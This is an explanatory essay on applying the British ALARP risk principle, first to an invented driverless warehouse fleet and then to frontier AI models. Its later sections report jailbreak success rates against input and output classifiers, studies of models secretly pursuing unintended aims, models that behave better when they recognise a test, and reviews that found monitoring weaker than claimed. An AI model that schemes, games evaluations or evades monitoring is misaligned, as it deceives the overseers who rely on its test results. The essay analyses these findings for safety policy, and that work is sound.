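In ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), the safety consultancy Adelard argued that AI adds complexity and therefore risk. To show that the risk is ALARP, a safety case will very probably have to show that the AI is necessary, including why nothing simpler could do the same job. The warehouse company would have to explain why it needs a learned detector instead of a fence, a laser scanner and a timetable that keeps people out.

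Doing without AI has risks of its own. A robot that inspects a radioactive building may spare workers from going inside. If the building is deteriorating, a robot that can start this year may be safer than a simpler one that will take five years to develop. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), which describes a project on two uses of AI, allows duty holders to consider the relevant risks over a plant's whole lifetime. A comparison of options should therefore include the risk of doing without AI, or of waiting. The UK government's *Ways of Working*, a set of principles for the nuclear industry from November 2025, also calls for an open-minded and flexible approach to demonstrating ALARP.

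A company can also use AI without relying on it for safety. Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, think research focuses too much on making the AI itself safe. Proving that a large neural network is safe may be impossible, and restricting it enough to allow a proof may defeat the purpose of using it. In their example, AI can run a car's cruise control because a separate system prevents collisions, using radar or laser sensors and simple rules. They also suggest keeping the car in its lane with a cable under the road, which would be very expensive on public roads but might be quite cheap in a warehouse yard.

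For a plant that already has a control program and an independent safety function, Winther and Fredriksen propose adding the AI and a monitor. The monitor checks the state of the plant many times a minute and switches control between the AI and the old program accordingly. If the AI lets the plant drift towards an unsafe state, the old program takes over. If that fails too, the safety function shuts the plant down. The AI could continue to learn, since nobody is relying on it for safety. Winther and Fredriksen conclude that the plant will be as safe as before, provided that the AI and the monitor cannot interfere with the safety function. Mistakes by the AI would then mainly affect reliability, by causing unwanted shutdowns.

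This underestimates the risk for the chemical plant, because its shutdown function sometimes fails and every additional demand adds some risk. With an AI controller like the energy-saving one, which made an explosion ten times as likely, the monitor and the old program would have to stop the pressure running out of control nine times in ten to bring the risk back to its old level. The owner therefore needs evidence about both, which should still be much easier to get than evidence about the AI because both are conventional software.

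Some systems have no independent safety function. There, Winther and Fredriksen want the developer to show three things:

- The monitor notices the danger and hands over control before the system becomes unsafe.
- The old program can recover from the situation it is given.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can stop the old program from working.

Whether switching to another program can prevent an accident depends on how quickly things go wrong. If a tank overheats over an hour, there is plenty of time to switch. If a truck needs 4 metres to stop and is 3 metres from a person, no other program can brake in time.

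Options can also change over time. ONR suggests that extra protection may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation, until people understand the AI's risks better. The warehouse company could put a supervisor in each truck for the first six months. ONR also wants duty holders to consider quick, simple measures that reduce the risk while they prepare better ones, so the company could lower the speed limit at once and build the fence later.

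### Justifying the search

The company must also explain how widely it searched. Menon and colleagues point out that the law requires this justification for an ALARP claim, because the duty holder has to show that there is no reasonably practicable way to reduce the risk further. They note that the designs a company considers may not include one that is ALARP, as could happen if the warehouse company looked only at detectors.

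No search can cover everything, and ONR expects the effort to be proportionate to the risk. It wants the search to start from the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations as well as complete solutions. The people who work in the yard should take part, because they may know of a blind corner that isn't on any plan. A useful record would include who took part, which industries and suppliers they looked at, what they left out and the date, so that an inspector can suggest a missing option without repeating the whole search.

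### An invented fleet

In this invented example, the warehouse company plans to run a fleet of driverless trucks for ten years. It expects 0.004 deaths a year, or one every 250 years on average, all among its workers. It values preventing a death at £2 million and uses a disproportion factor of 3. The £2 million comes from *Journey to ALARP*, training slides that the Ministry of Defence (MOD) produced in 2019. A real company should look up the current value, but none of the decisions below would change unless it were at least about £2.8 million. A real company should also include injuries, which this example leaves out.

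With these figures, the company may have to spend up to £6 million for each death it expects to prevent. It considers two measures:

- **A speed limiter** costs £30,000 and halves the risk, preventing 0.02 deaths over ten years. The limit is 0.02 × £6 million = £120,000, so the company must fit it.
- **A second sensor** costs £90,000 and halves the risk that remains, preventing another 0.01 deaths. The limit is £60,000, so the company may decline it.

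The order in which the company considers the measures matters. If it had considered the sensor first, the sensor would have prevented 0.02 deaths, and its £90,000 cost would have been below the £120,000 limit. The limiter would then have prevented another 0.01 deaths for £30,000, and the company would have had to buy both.

Menon and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing complete designs. Suppose a design costs C and leaves N expected deaths. Put in these terms, it is ALARP unless there is a safer design, with cost C′ and N′ expected deaths, that is either cheaper or satisfies

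(N − N′) / (C′ − C) > f

where f is the agreed minimum number of deaths prevented per pound. For this fleet, f is one death per £6 million.

| Design | Cost | Expected deaths in ten years | ALARP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | £0 | 0.04 | No: the limiter prevents deaths at £1.5 million each |
| Limiter only | £30,000 | 0.02 | Yes: adding the sensor would cost £9 million per death prevented |
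| Sensor only | £90,000 | 0.02 | No: adding the limiter would cost £3 million per death prevented |
| Both | £120,000 | 0.01 | Yes: it is the safest design available |

The company can therefore stop at the limiter. The court in *Edwards* weighed the precaution against the risk it would remove, and the sensor on its own costs 4.5 times the value of the risk reduction it adds. An inspector might object that ONR expects the safest reasonably practicable combination, and that the two measures together cost £120,000, less than the £180,000 limit for the 0.03 deaths they prevent. But most of that benefit comes from the cheap limiter. The company should record both comparisons so that the inspector can see why it relied on the one for the sensor alone.

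The case should also record the price at which the decision would change. The sensor is worth up to £6,000 for each year the fleet will remain in service, so anyone who sees a new quotation can tell whether to reopen the decision. The MOD tells its staff that explaining "what you didn't do" is as important as explaining what they did.

### Why each hazard can pass and the system still fail

A real fleet has many hazards, and the risk from each one can be ALARP even when the risk from the whole system is not. Menon and colleagues examined safety cases from several industries and found that a common argument was that the whole system's risk is ALARP because each hazard's risk is, typically with no justification for that step.

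A measure may help with several hazards, so its cost should be compared with its total benefit. Suppose a better positioning system costs £50,000 and would reduce collisions with people, collisions between trucks and falls from the loading dock. Each reduction is worth £20,000 with the disproportion factor included. An engineer who considers only one of these hazards will reject the system as too expensive, but the benefits total £60,000, so the company has to buy it. Menon and colleagues give the example of static analysis tools, whose cost may be justified only if the company uses them on several systems.

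Measures against different hazards may also depend on the same limited resource. The company might rely on one remote supervisor to help any truck that can't handle a situation on its own. That could be adequate for glare, a blocked lane or a dirty camera considered separately. But when a storm causes all three at once, the supervisor can't help every truck, so the measure is no longer adequate for any of these hazards.

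A measure against one hazard can make another worse. Menon and colleagues note that protection against fire on a submarine may increase the risk of drowning. A truck that brakes harder may hit fewer people but drop more of its load. An ALARP argument can also fail because its list of hazards is incomplete, because it counts the same source of risk twice, or because one fault can disable several systems that engineers assumed were independent.

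The mistake can also work the other way, because making the whole system safer may require accepting more risk in one part. Training military crews only in daylight would make training safer, but the crews would then face darkness for the first time on operations. More realistic training may reduce the total risk even though the training on its own is no longer ALARP. If separate teams are responsible for training and operations, and each must make its own ALARP claim, neither may be able to accept more risk in training to reduce the total. Menon and colleagues say that such separate claims are relatively common in the purchase of complex military systems.

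Even a correct analysis of the whole system may not settle which design to choose. Imagine two designs that cost the same and prevent the same number of deaths. One reduces risk only for the loaders, who face the highest risk, while the other divides the reduction between loaders and drivers. Menon and colleagues call the first aim "fairness in outcome" and the second "fairness in improvement". ALARP doesn't determine which is right, so the company should say which it chose and why.

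### Average risk or worst case

The company's figure of 0.004 deaths a year is an estimate. Its engineers might think it is the average of the plausible values and that the true rate could be as high as 0.01. Menon and colleagues found no consensus on whether an ALARP argument should use the expected risk or the worst-case estimate.

The choice can decide whether the company has to buy the sensor. At a rate of 0.01, the limiter leaves 0.005 deaths a year, and the sensor prevents half of these, or 0.025 deaths in ten years. The cost limit rises from £60,000 to £150,000, so the company has to buy the £90,000 sensor.

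Using the average makes sense for a company with many risks to reduce. If it used the worst case for each one, it would spend most on the risks it understood least, which might not be the largest. ONR also warns against combining pessimistic assumptions. But the average is easy to manipulate when there is little evidence. The company has the burden of proof, so it should not benefit from that lack of evidence by choosing an average that lets it refuse a measure.

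It seems best to use averages to decide which measures to buy first, and cautious estimates to justify refusing one. This fits HSE's cost-benefit checklist, under which a cost slightly above the limit is not a convincing reason to refuse a measure unless the inputs are already cautious. The sensor costs only 1.5 times the limit, so the company's refusal is sound only if 0.004 is a cautious estimate. The rest of the example assumes it is.

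If it were not, the company could pay for better evidence. It could justify refusing the sensor at any rate below 0.006 deaths a year. A £10,000 study that ruled out higher rates would save the company £80,000 without making anyone in the yard safer. Menon and colleagues accept that spending on confidence may sometimes be a reasonable alternative to spending on risk reduction. However, the study must be capable of finding a higher rate, and the company must buy the sensor if it does.

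### When a better measure appears

A decision to reject a risk-reduction measure is valid only while the facts behind it hold. MOD describes ALARP as a "judgement about a risk today" and warns in its slides that the judgement will eventually stop being true as standards, technology and knowledge change and equipment wears out.

HSE expects the owner of an existing system to compare it with current good practice, even if that practice is newer than the system. When a standard becomes stricter, the owner must check whether the system can meet the new version, and upgrade it if that is reasonably practicable. HSE accepts that an old system may not be able to meet everything it expects of a new one, in which case the owner should look for partial or alternative measures. A new system has to meet current good practice from the start, so the company can't copy the safety case for its old trucks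 when it buys new ones.

Two years later, the price of the sensor has fallen to £40,000. The fleet has eight years left, so the sensor would prevent 0.008 deaths and the limit is now £48,000. The company must buy it. The limit fell because the sensor would have fewer years to prevent deaths, but the price fell faster.

New evidence can reverse this result. If trials show that the sensor removes only 30 per cent of the remaining risk, it would prevent 0.0048 deaths in eight years. The limit would then be £28,800, and the company could decline the sensor. But the trials would have to show that the sensor removes less than about 42 per cent of the risk, because at that level or above the company has to buy it. A result of "30 per cent, but possibly 50" would not be enough to justify declining it.

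Companies also have a reason to underestimate how long they will keep a system. If the company had planned to run the fleet for 16 years, the original limit would have been £96,000 and the company would have had to buy the sensor at the first price. MOD calls this life extension "creep". ONR may accept a short remaining life as a reason not to improve a plant, but only if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. A company that relies on such a date should reconsider every improvement it rejected on that basis before extending the system's life.

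A duty holder does not have to buy every improvement. MOD repeats HSE's warning that ALARP doesn't mean continually raising standards, and that a high standard is not automatically ALARP because a few employers have adopted it. Changing a learned component can also be expensive. Adelard found that developers have to repeat most of the testing when they update the model or its training data. If a better detector costs £10,000 and the repeated tests cost £35,000, the company can count £45,000 as the cost of the measure, but it cannot include tests it would have run anyway.

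### What should reopen the case

The company can decide in advance which events will reopen the case, and what to check after each one:

| Event | What the company should check |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the detector | Most of the test results |
| The trucks get a new use, such as night shifts | The description of the setting, and the hazards that follow from it |
| An accident or near miss | Whether the case had considered this kind of event, and whether the estimated risk is still believable |
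| A measure becomes cheaper | Every option it rejected because of cost |
| New evidence about a measure | The estimated effect, whether the news is good or bad |
| A standard changes | The differences between the trucks and the new version |
| The company keeps the fleet for longer | Every refusal that relied on the number of years left |

An accident can be strong evidence against an estimate of the risk. With the limiter fitted, the company expects 0.002 deaths a year. If that is right, the chance of a death in the first two years is only about 1 in 250. After a death, the company should probably stop relying on the estimate until it understands what happened. Near misses are even more useful because they are more common and can show that the estimate is wrong before anyone dies.

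Some changes happen too slowly to attract attention, so the company also needs fixed dates for reviewing the case. ONR expects nuclear sites to review their safety cases at least every ten years, and sooner if standards or operations change significantly. But ten years is the whole life of the fleet, and the price of a sensor can halve in two years, so a yearly review seems more sensible here. Some detectors may need one every few months. Adelard warned that a safety case would expire even faster if a component continued to learn in use, and suggested not allowing such components as one solution.

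If a review finds a problem, the company should act before the permanent solution is ready, for example by slowing the trucks down until the new sensors arrive. ONR does not generally accept that a short duration alone justifies a higher risk, and MOD lists an open-ended promise to reach ALARP later as a common mistake. The company must therefore set a delivery date for the sensors and make someone responsible for meeting it.

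### Signs of a failed case

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, found that operators at its base did not know the original case existed. Only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, gave full access to it. He criticised this and similar cases for, among other things, their enormous length, obscure language and use of consultants who may never have seen the aircraft. ONR reproduces his criticisms for its inspectors. Such cases set out to argue that the aircraft was safe, when they should have looked for reasons it might not be.

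ONR describes a related failure in which the duty holder makes its decisions first and has the ALARP arguments "bolted on" at the end. An inspector can often detect this from the dates. If the warehouse company ordered its trucks in March and studied the alternatives in June, the study probably didn't influence the order. Another sign is a list of only bad alternatives, such as one that includes three expensive detectors but no fence.

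Deciding first can also change the result of the calculation. Suppose a company should spend up to £50,000 on a fence, with the disproportion factor included. Before the company lays out its yard, the fence would cost £20,000, so the company must build it. Once the lanes and charging points are in place, the fence would cost £70,000 because they would have to be moved, and the cost appears grossly disproportionate. HSE's comparison for an existing system starts from the current situation, so the later calculation may be correct. But the company should have built the fence when it cost £20,000, and an honest record would include that missed chance.

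MOD's list of mistakes includes accepting a risk because the budget has run out, changing the limit for tolerable risk after a failure, and keeping poor records. ONR adds unchallenged expert opinion and heavy reliance on probabilities or procedures to make up for weak engineering. ONR also expects a safety case to be transparent about any use of AI in writing it. A language model can produce a long, fluent case for almost any design, so an inspector may learn more by asking a truck supervisor what to do when it starts to snow and checking the answer against the safety case.

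## Applying the test to general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model, the kind behind chat assistants and coding agents, isn't confined to one job in one place as a warehouse truck is, so more can go wrong. The same model may help with a school essay and run commands on a hospital's computers. Developers of the most capable models, called frontier models, still have to decide which safety measures to adopt and when they may stop adding more.

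### What is different about these models

The procedure in the previous section starts by defining what the system will do, and where. For a frontier model, the answer is often "anything, for anyone with an account". Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, accept that a safety case may have to cover such open-ended use. The developer can still set limits, but they concern access: who may use the model, which tools it can operate and whether anyone monitors it.

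*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three more differences. Developers discover what a model can do after they have trained it, whereas the designer of a shutdown function decides beforehand what it will do. Often there is no agreed right answer to test against, so developers argue that the model is no worse than whatever people used before, which may never have been assessed either. A company that builds on someone else's model can't prevent it from changing. If the warehouse company used a language model to dispatch its trucks, the developer could update the model without notice, and the company would not know that it should reopen its safety case.

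The possible harm is also much larger. A truck might kill one or two people, but people worry that someone will use a frontier model to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon, or that a model will escape human control. Nobody has accident records to estimate how often such events will happen. Each release brings new capabilities, so an estimate for this year's model may be badly wrong for next year's.

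### How far British law reaches the developer

The employer that uses the model has the clearest duty, whoever made it, and the developer's duty is less certain. Section 6 of the 1974 Act places duties on anyone who designs, manufactures, imports or supplies an "article for use at work", which means plant designed for people to use at work, or a component of it. The Act's definition of plant covers machinery, equipment and appliances, and does not mention software. A model that a manufacturer builds into a robot arm is probably part of the machine. It is much less clear whether a model that people use through a website is an article at all, or whether its developer designed it for use at work when most people use it at home.

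Section 3 is broader, requiring employers to conduct their business so that, so far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people outside their employment to health or safety risks. A company that trains and releases models from a London office is an employer conducting a business, and on a wide reading, the people at risk could include victims of an attack that the model made easier. A criminal's part in the harm does not obviously rule this out, since HSE already expects employers to protect staff from violence by the public. But many steps separate a model's release from a stranger's crime, and no British court appears to have decided whether the duty extends that far. It is also unclear who would enforce such a duty, because HSE's published position on AI concerns workplaces and products for work.

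Many frontier models come from companies in the United States and China. The Act applies mainly to activities in Great Britain, so a British employer that uses a foreign model may be the only duty holder a regulator can act against. That employer may know little about how the developer trained the model.

For most frontier developers, ALARP is currently a voluntary method, and much of the literature treats it that way.

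### Limits on risk and limits on capability

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of limit that a developer or regulator could set:

- **Compute thresholds** depend on how much computing went into training the model. They are easy to check but say little about risk, so they should serve only to pick out models that need a closer look.
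- **Capability thresholds** depend on what the model can do, such as giving useful help with a weapon. Reaching one triggers extra safeguards.
- **Risk thresholds** state how likely a given harm may be. They address what people actually care about, but depend on estimates that nobody can yet make reliably.

ALARP applies between two risk thresholds, as in HSE's three regions of risk. Mitigation costs affect how much a developer must do when risk is below the upper threshold, but they do not change the threshold itself.

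Setting a limit in advance prevents a company from deciding, once it has an expensive model ready to sell, that the risk is acceptable after all. But it also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting a scenario into stages and asking separate assessors about each, so that no assessor can steer the final estimate.

Their main recommendation is to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to base most decisions on the latter. Suppose a regulator decides that a model must not add more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people. Analysts think that 20 groups a year attempt a serious attack and that one successful attack in 1,000 would kill that many. If x is the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success, then

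20 × x × 0.001 ≤ 0.0001, so x ≤ 0.005.

The capability threshold is therefore the point at which the model raises the success rate by half a percentage point. If the rate without the model is 1 per cent, a trial would need about 7,700 people with the model and as many without it to detect this increase reliably. The developer will almost certainly run a much smaller trial and rely on judgement. The inputs are also guesses. If one successful attack in 100 killed 1,000 people, the threshold would be ten times stricter. Koessler and colleagues accept this weakness, and say that for now risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them.

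### When the harm has no upper bound

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that ordinary risk assessment does not work if a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, because the severity "would appear to be infinite". They argue that ALARP eases this difficulty by allowing a developer to deploy the model once further risk reductions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

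If V is infinite, D × R × V is infinite for any measure that reduces the risk at all, so the developer may never refuse one. Not releasing the model is such a measure, and its cost is finite, so the test would forbid every release. The test also could not rank measures, because one that removed half the risk and one that removed a millionth of it would both have infinite value.

The developer could choose a finite value instead. At £2 million a life, the figure in the invented fleet example, the deaths of 8 billion people would be valued at £16,000 trillion. With a disproportion factor of 10, removing a 1 in a billion chance of extinction would justify spending up to £160 million, and removing a 1 in a million chance would justify up to £160 billion. Experts could easily disagree about the probability by a factor of 1,000, so the calculation does little to settle how much the developer should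 spend.

A finite value also creates the opposite problem, because the cost of holding the model back is everything the developer and others would have gained from it. The next table gives the largest extinction risk that a developer could justify not removing under the same formula and factor of 10.

| What the developer counts as the cost of holding back | Amount | Extinction risk it could keep |
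|---|---|---|
| Its own lost profit | £10 billion | 1 in 16 million |
| Gains to the wider economy | £1 trillion | 1 in 160,000 |
| Somewhat more than a year of world output | £100 trillion | 1 in 1,600 |
| Gains over several centuries | £16,000 trillion | 1 in 10 |

In the third row, the developer would pass the test while imposing an average of 5 million deaths. HSE's checklist lets a duty holder count unavoidable lost production, which is closer to the first row. But a developer that sincerely expects its model to cure most diseases will want to count more, and a large enough promised benefit can justify any risk. The comparison therefore needs an upper limit on risk that does not depend on benefits. Koessler and colleagues place this limit above the ALARP region.

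HSE's existing limit for the public would be too weak for events that could kill everyone. It allows an individual a risk of death of up to 1 in 10,000 a year. If an event would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year would just meet the limit, even though it amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A limit on the probability of the event itself is needed, but regulators disagree widely about where to set one. A survey that Koessler and colleagues cite compares limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For transporting dangerous substances, a British body treated a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss figures were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion.

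Only the procedure in the proposal by Feakins and colleagues can still be used for general-purpose AI models. A developer can list the further measures and explain why it rejected each one, even when nobody can quantify the harm. This is useful as long as someone has already set a limit on the risk and the developer does not present its explanations as proof that the model's risk is below that limit.

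### Why a safety case is not a checklist

Several developers have published frameworks that set out capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. Buhl and colleagues say that a safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough, and that a record of following the framework does not do this on its own. The developer must also justify the framework itself by explaining why a model below the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk.

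They sketch a case for a model open to anyone with a free account. The case aims to show that the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. That figure falls within the British limits above but not the Swiss ones. The argument is that the model lacks the ability to cause such harm even if it tries. The evidence includes capability tests, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much users could improve the model with new tools and prompts. The case allows for a year of such improvements, and once they use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

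Regulators could instead write rules that require particular tests and safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think rules are cheaper to comply with and easier for outsiders to check, while safety cases are better when experts can't specify what works, rules are slow to change, and developers know much more than the regulator. They expect all three conditions to hold for frontier AI. The third condition is also a problem for safety cases, because the regulator has to judge an argument written by people who know more than it does and want to release the model.

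Their sketch omits ALARP's duty to look for further reductions once the risk is below the objective. The developer could stop there even if a cheap filter would halve the remaining risk. If the chance of killing 1,000 people were 1 in 10 million a year, halving it would justify spending only about £1,000 a year, at £2 million a life and a disproportion factor of 10. If the chance were actually 1 in 1,000, the filter would justify spending £10 million a year. The duty to look further is therefore most useful as protection against a mistake in the estimate.

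Feakins and colleagues make a different criticism. They find that most safety cases for frontier models concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Aircraft engineers support the case that an engine is safe with their design decisions as well as its test results. The timing of a safety measure also affects its cost, as with the warehouse fence that was cheap only before the company laid out its yard. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data fairly cheaply at the start. Removing its influence later means training the model again, and a developer who begins the safety case at that point may correctly conclude that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

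Feakins and colleagues also compare developers' capability levels with safety integrity levels (SILs), since both link a grade to a set of safeguards. They would like industry standards for each level. Capability levels share the weakness of SILs, because someone still has to measure whether the safeguards work.

### What measurements of the safeguards show

**Removing material from training data.** The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The model is still far more capable of attacks than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent. The removal cancelled about a sixth of the increase between the two models.

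Nobody can calculate R from these figures. The removal may have prevented much more than a tenth of the harm if the tasks the model can no longer do are the hardest and most damaging ones, or almost none if they are tasks that attackers seldom need. Moonshot also published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough computing power can train it further and may be able to restore the lost abilities.

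O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested that last possibility for biological weapons in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering dangerous topics from the data. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they were much smaller than frontier models. Filtering may work better for biological weapons than it did for hacking because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill, which developers want to keep.

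**Blocking harmful requests and answers.** In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the developer Anthropic tested separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Of 10,000 attempts to trick the model into giving dangerous help, 86 per cent succeeded without the screening and 4.4 per cent with it. The screening raised the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the amount of computing required by 23.7 per cent. When Anthropic then invited the public to break a version of the system, four of 339 participants got through all eight levels.

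The screening cut the success rate of each attempt by 95 per cent, from 86 to 4.4 per cent, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 4.4 per cent chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would succeed at least once about 89 per cent of the time, and the screening would prevent only about a tenth of such attacks. If the developer closed the account after five attempts, the attacker's chance would fall to about 20 per cent. These figures are only a guide, because real attempts are not independent and a banned user can open another account. They still show that a cheap rule about closing accounts could reduce risk more than another improvement to the screening. A developer would discover this only by asking what else it could do to reduce the risk.

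The cost of screening has also fallen quickly. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that uses a fortieth of the computing power of the researchers' initial single classifier and refuses 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic. A developer that rejected screening as too expensive in 2025 would have had to reconsider within a year.

**Training models to behave.** Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing group Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The researchers trained models to reason about a set of safety rules before acting, and the rate of such behaviour in tests fell from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Feakins and colleagues suggest that the developer may accept what is left as residual risk. Under ALARP, it could do so only after considering further measures. Some of the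 improvement may also not carry over to real use, because the researchers found that models behave better when they recognise a test.

**Automating the search for measures.** Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), had AI agents work as safety researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

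This is more relevant to C than to R. If agents can search for further measures, a duty holder has a weaker case for arguing that the search itself would cost too much. But the agents had a score to improve for each failure, and no such score exists for a failure that nobody has characterised. A method that works on a small model also may not work on a frontier one.

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment"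 and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested, based on examples left out of the public version.

An ALARP case depends on why a risk is low as well as how low it is. Suppose a model's limited abilities keep the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in a million a year, and monitoring would halve it. If the next model is more capable and the chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the same monitoring removes 1,000 times as much risk. The developer would then be wrong to reject monitoring as too expensive, even if that was the right decision for the first model. A developer whose case rests on limited capability therefore has to redo it before each more capable release, which requires evidence about safeguards that it may never have collected.

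### The lists now forming

Three sets of measures could become good practice for frontier models.

The European Union's list is the most detailed. It is the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*). The chapter applies to the few models that the AI Act treats as posing systemic risk. These models have their own obligations under the Act, separate from the risk-management article for high-risk systems. In a statement reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chairs describe the code as one way of complying with those obligations. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* notes that following the code does not by itself guarantee compliance. The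 code therefore offers weaker assurance than harmonised standards, which provide a presumption of conformity.

The code requires each provider to write its own framework. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the provider defines measurable tiers of risk in advance, based mainly on capabilities, and decides for itself which are acceptable. The provider should release a model only if every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. BCLP, a law firm, lists safeguards from the code, such as filtering training data, changing the model's behaviour and opening access in stages. The provider must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason to doubt it.

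It is open to interpretation whether the code requires a provider to ask what else it could do to reduce risk. The code (Samwald et al.) requires "appropriate" safeguards, which it defines to include methods beyond the state of the art where necessary. But these safeguards are meant to bring each risk to a level the provider has chosen. Once the risk reaches that level, the code has no equivalent of gross disproportion that would require the provider to reduce it further, so a provider with a lenient risk tier can stop early.

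The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) does make it easier to find out who decided to accept a risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a provider must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. A risk owner is similar to a duty holder because a named person has to answer for accepting the risk.

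Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office is to encourage reviews of the code when appropriate, with no set interval. In practice, much of the updating happens through interpretation. A taskforce of signatories and the AI Office met for the fourth time in July 2026. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026) reports the AI Office's view that risk assessments should take into account data on how people actually use a model, and that providers may rely on marginal-risk clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence.

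Such clauses let a provider count only the risk its model adds to what others already create. ALARP has the same loophole. Suppose a safeguard stops 90 per cent of harmful requests, but 70 per cent of the people it turns away get the same help from a competitor. The safeguard then prevents only 27 per cent of the harm, and the developer may be able to call it too expensive. If the competitor reasons the same way, neither adopts a safeguard that would work well if both used it. Koessler and colleagues warn of this when they discuss which baseline to use. A regulator that applied ALARP to frontier models would probably need to assess R as if every developer adopted the measure.

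The AI Office can now enforce the obligations behind the code. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests to providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect.

Developers' own frameworks are the second list. Each company writes and revises its own, so it can add or remove a safeguard within weeks. Signatories of the EU code have to meet its 12-month minimum, and Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI has set out how its practices correspond to the code. A template from METR (2025), drawn mainly from the code, has headings for the effectiveness of safeguards and for when the developer expects to reach higher tiers, both of which would be useful in an ALARP case. But frameworks usually require more safeguards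 only when a model reaches the next threshold, and don't oblige the developer to look for any between thresholds.

The third list does not exist yet. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from accessing systems they were not meant to reach.

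The companies agreed dates on 3 December. They are to form the teams, hire the auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

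Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. An auditor will therefore check whether a company's controls work as the company itself intended. If a company's standard is to review 1 per cent of its agents' actions, an auditor can confirm that it does so without considering whether it could afford to review 10 per cent.

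| | EU code of practice | Developers' frameworks | US minimum internal standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who updates it | The AI Office encourages reviews, and interprets the code with signatories | The developer | The companies that signed the accord |
| How often | No fixed interval for the code; at least every 12 months for each provider's framework | When the developer chooses, subject to the EU minimum for signatories | The companies "meet regularly", with no fixed interval |
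| Whether it requires asking what else could be done | In part: until each risk reaches a level the provider chose | Usually only when a model reaches a new threshold | No such requirement in the accord |

A British inspector might eventually accept parts of these lists as good practice, but HSE's condition about the level of control would be hard to meet. The published measurements cover only a few of the safeguards, and most report blocked attempts or test scores rather than harm. The lists could be used sooner as a minimum, with the developer recording which further safeguards it considered.

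Developers could find practicable safeguards more easily if they shared what works, since one company's new safeguard is a practicable option for the others. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns that meetings to set common standards may raise antitrust concerns, and reports that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. An agreement to delay a release is the measure most exposed to such a claim, and it may also remove the most risk.
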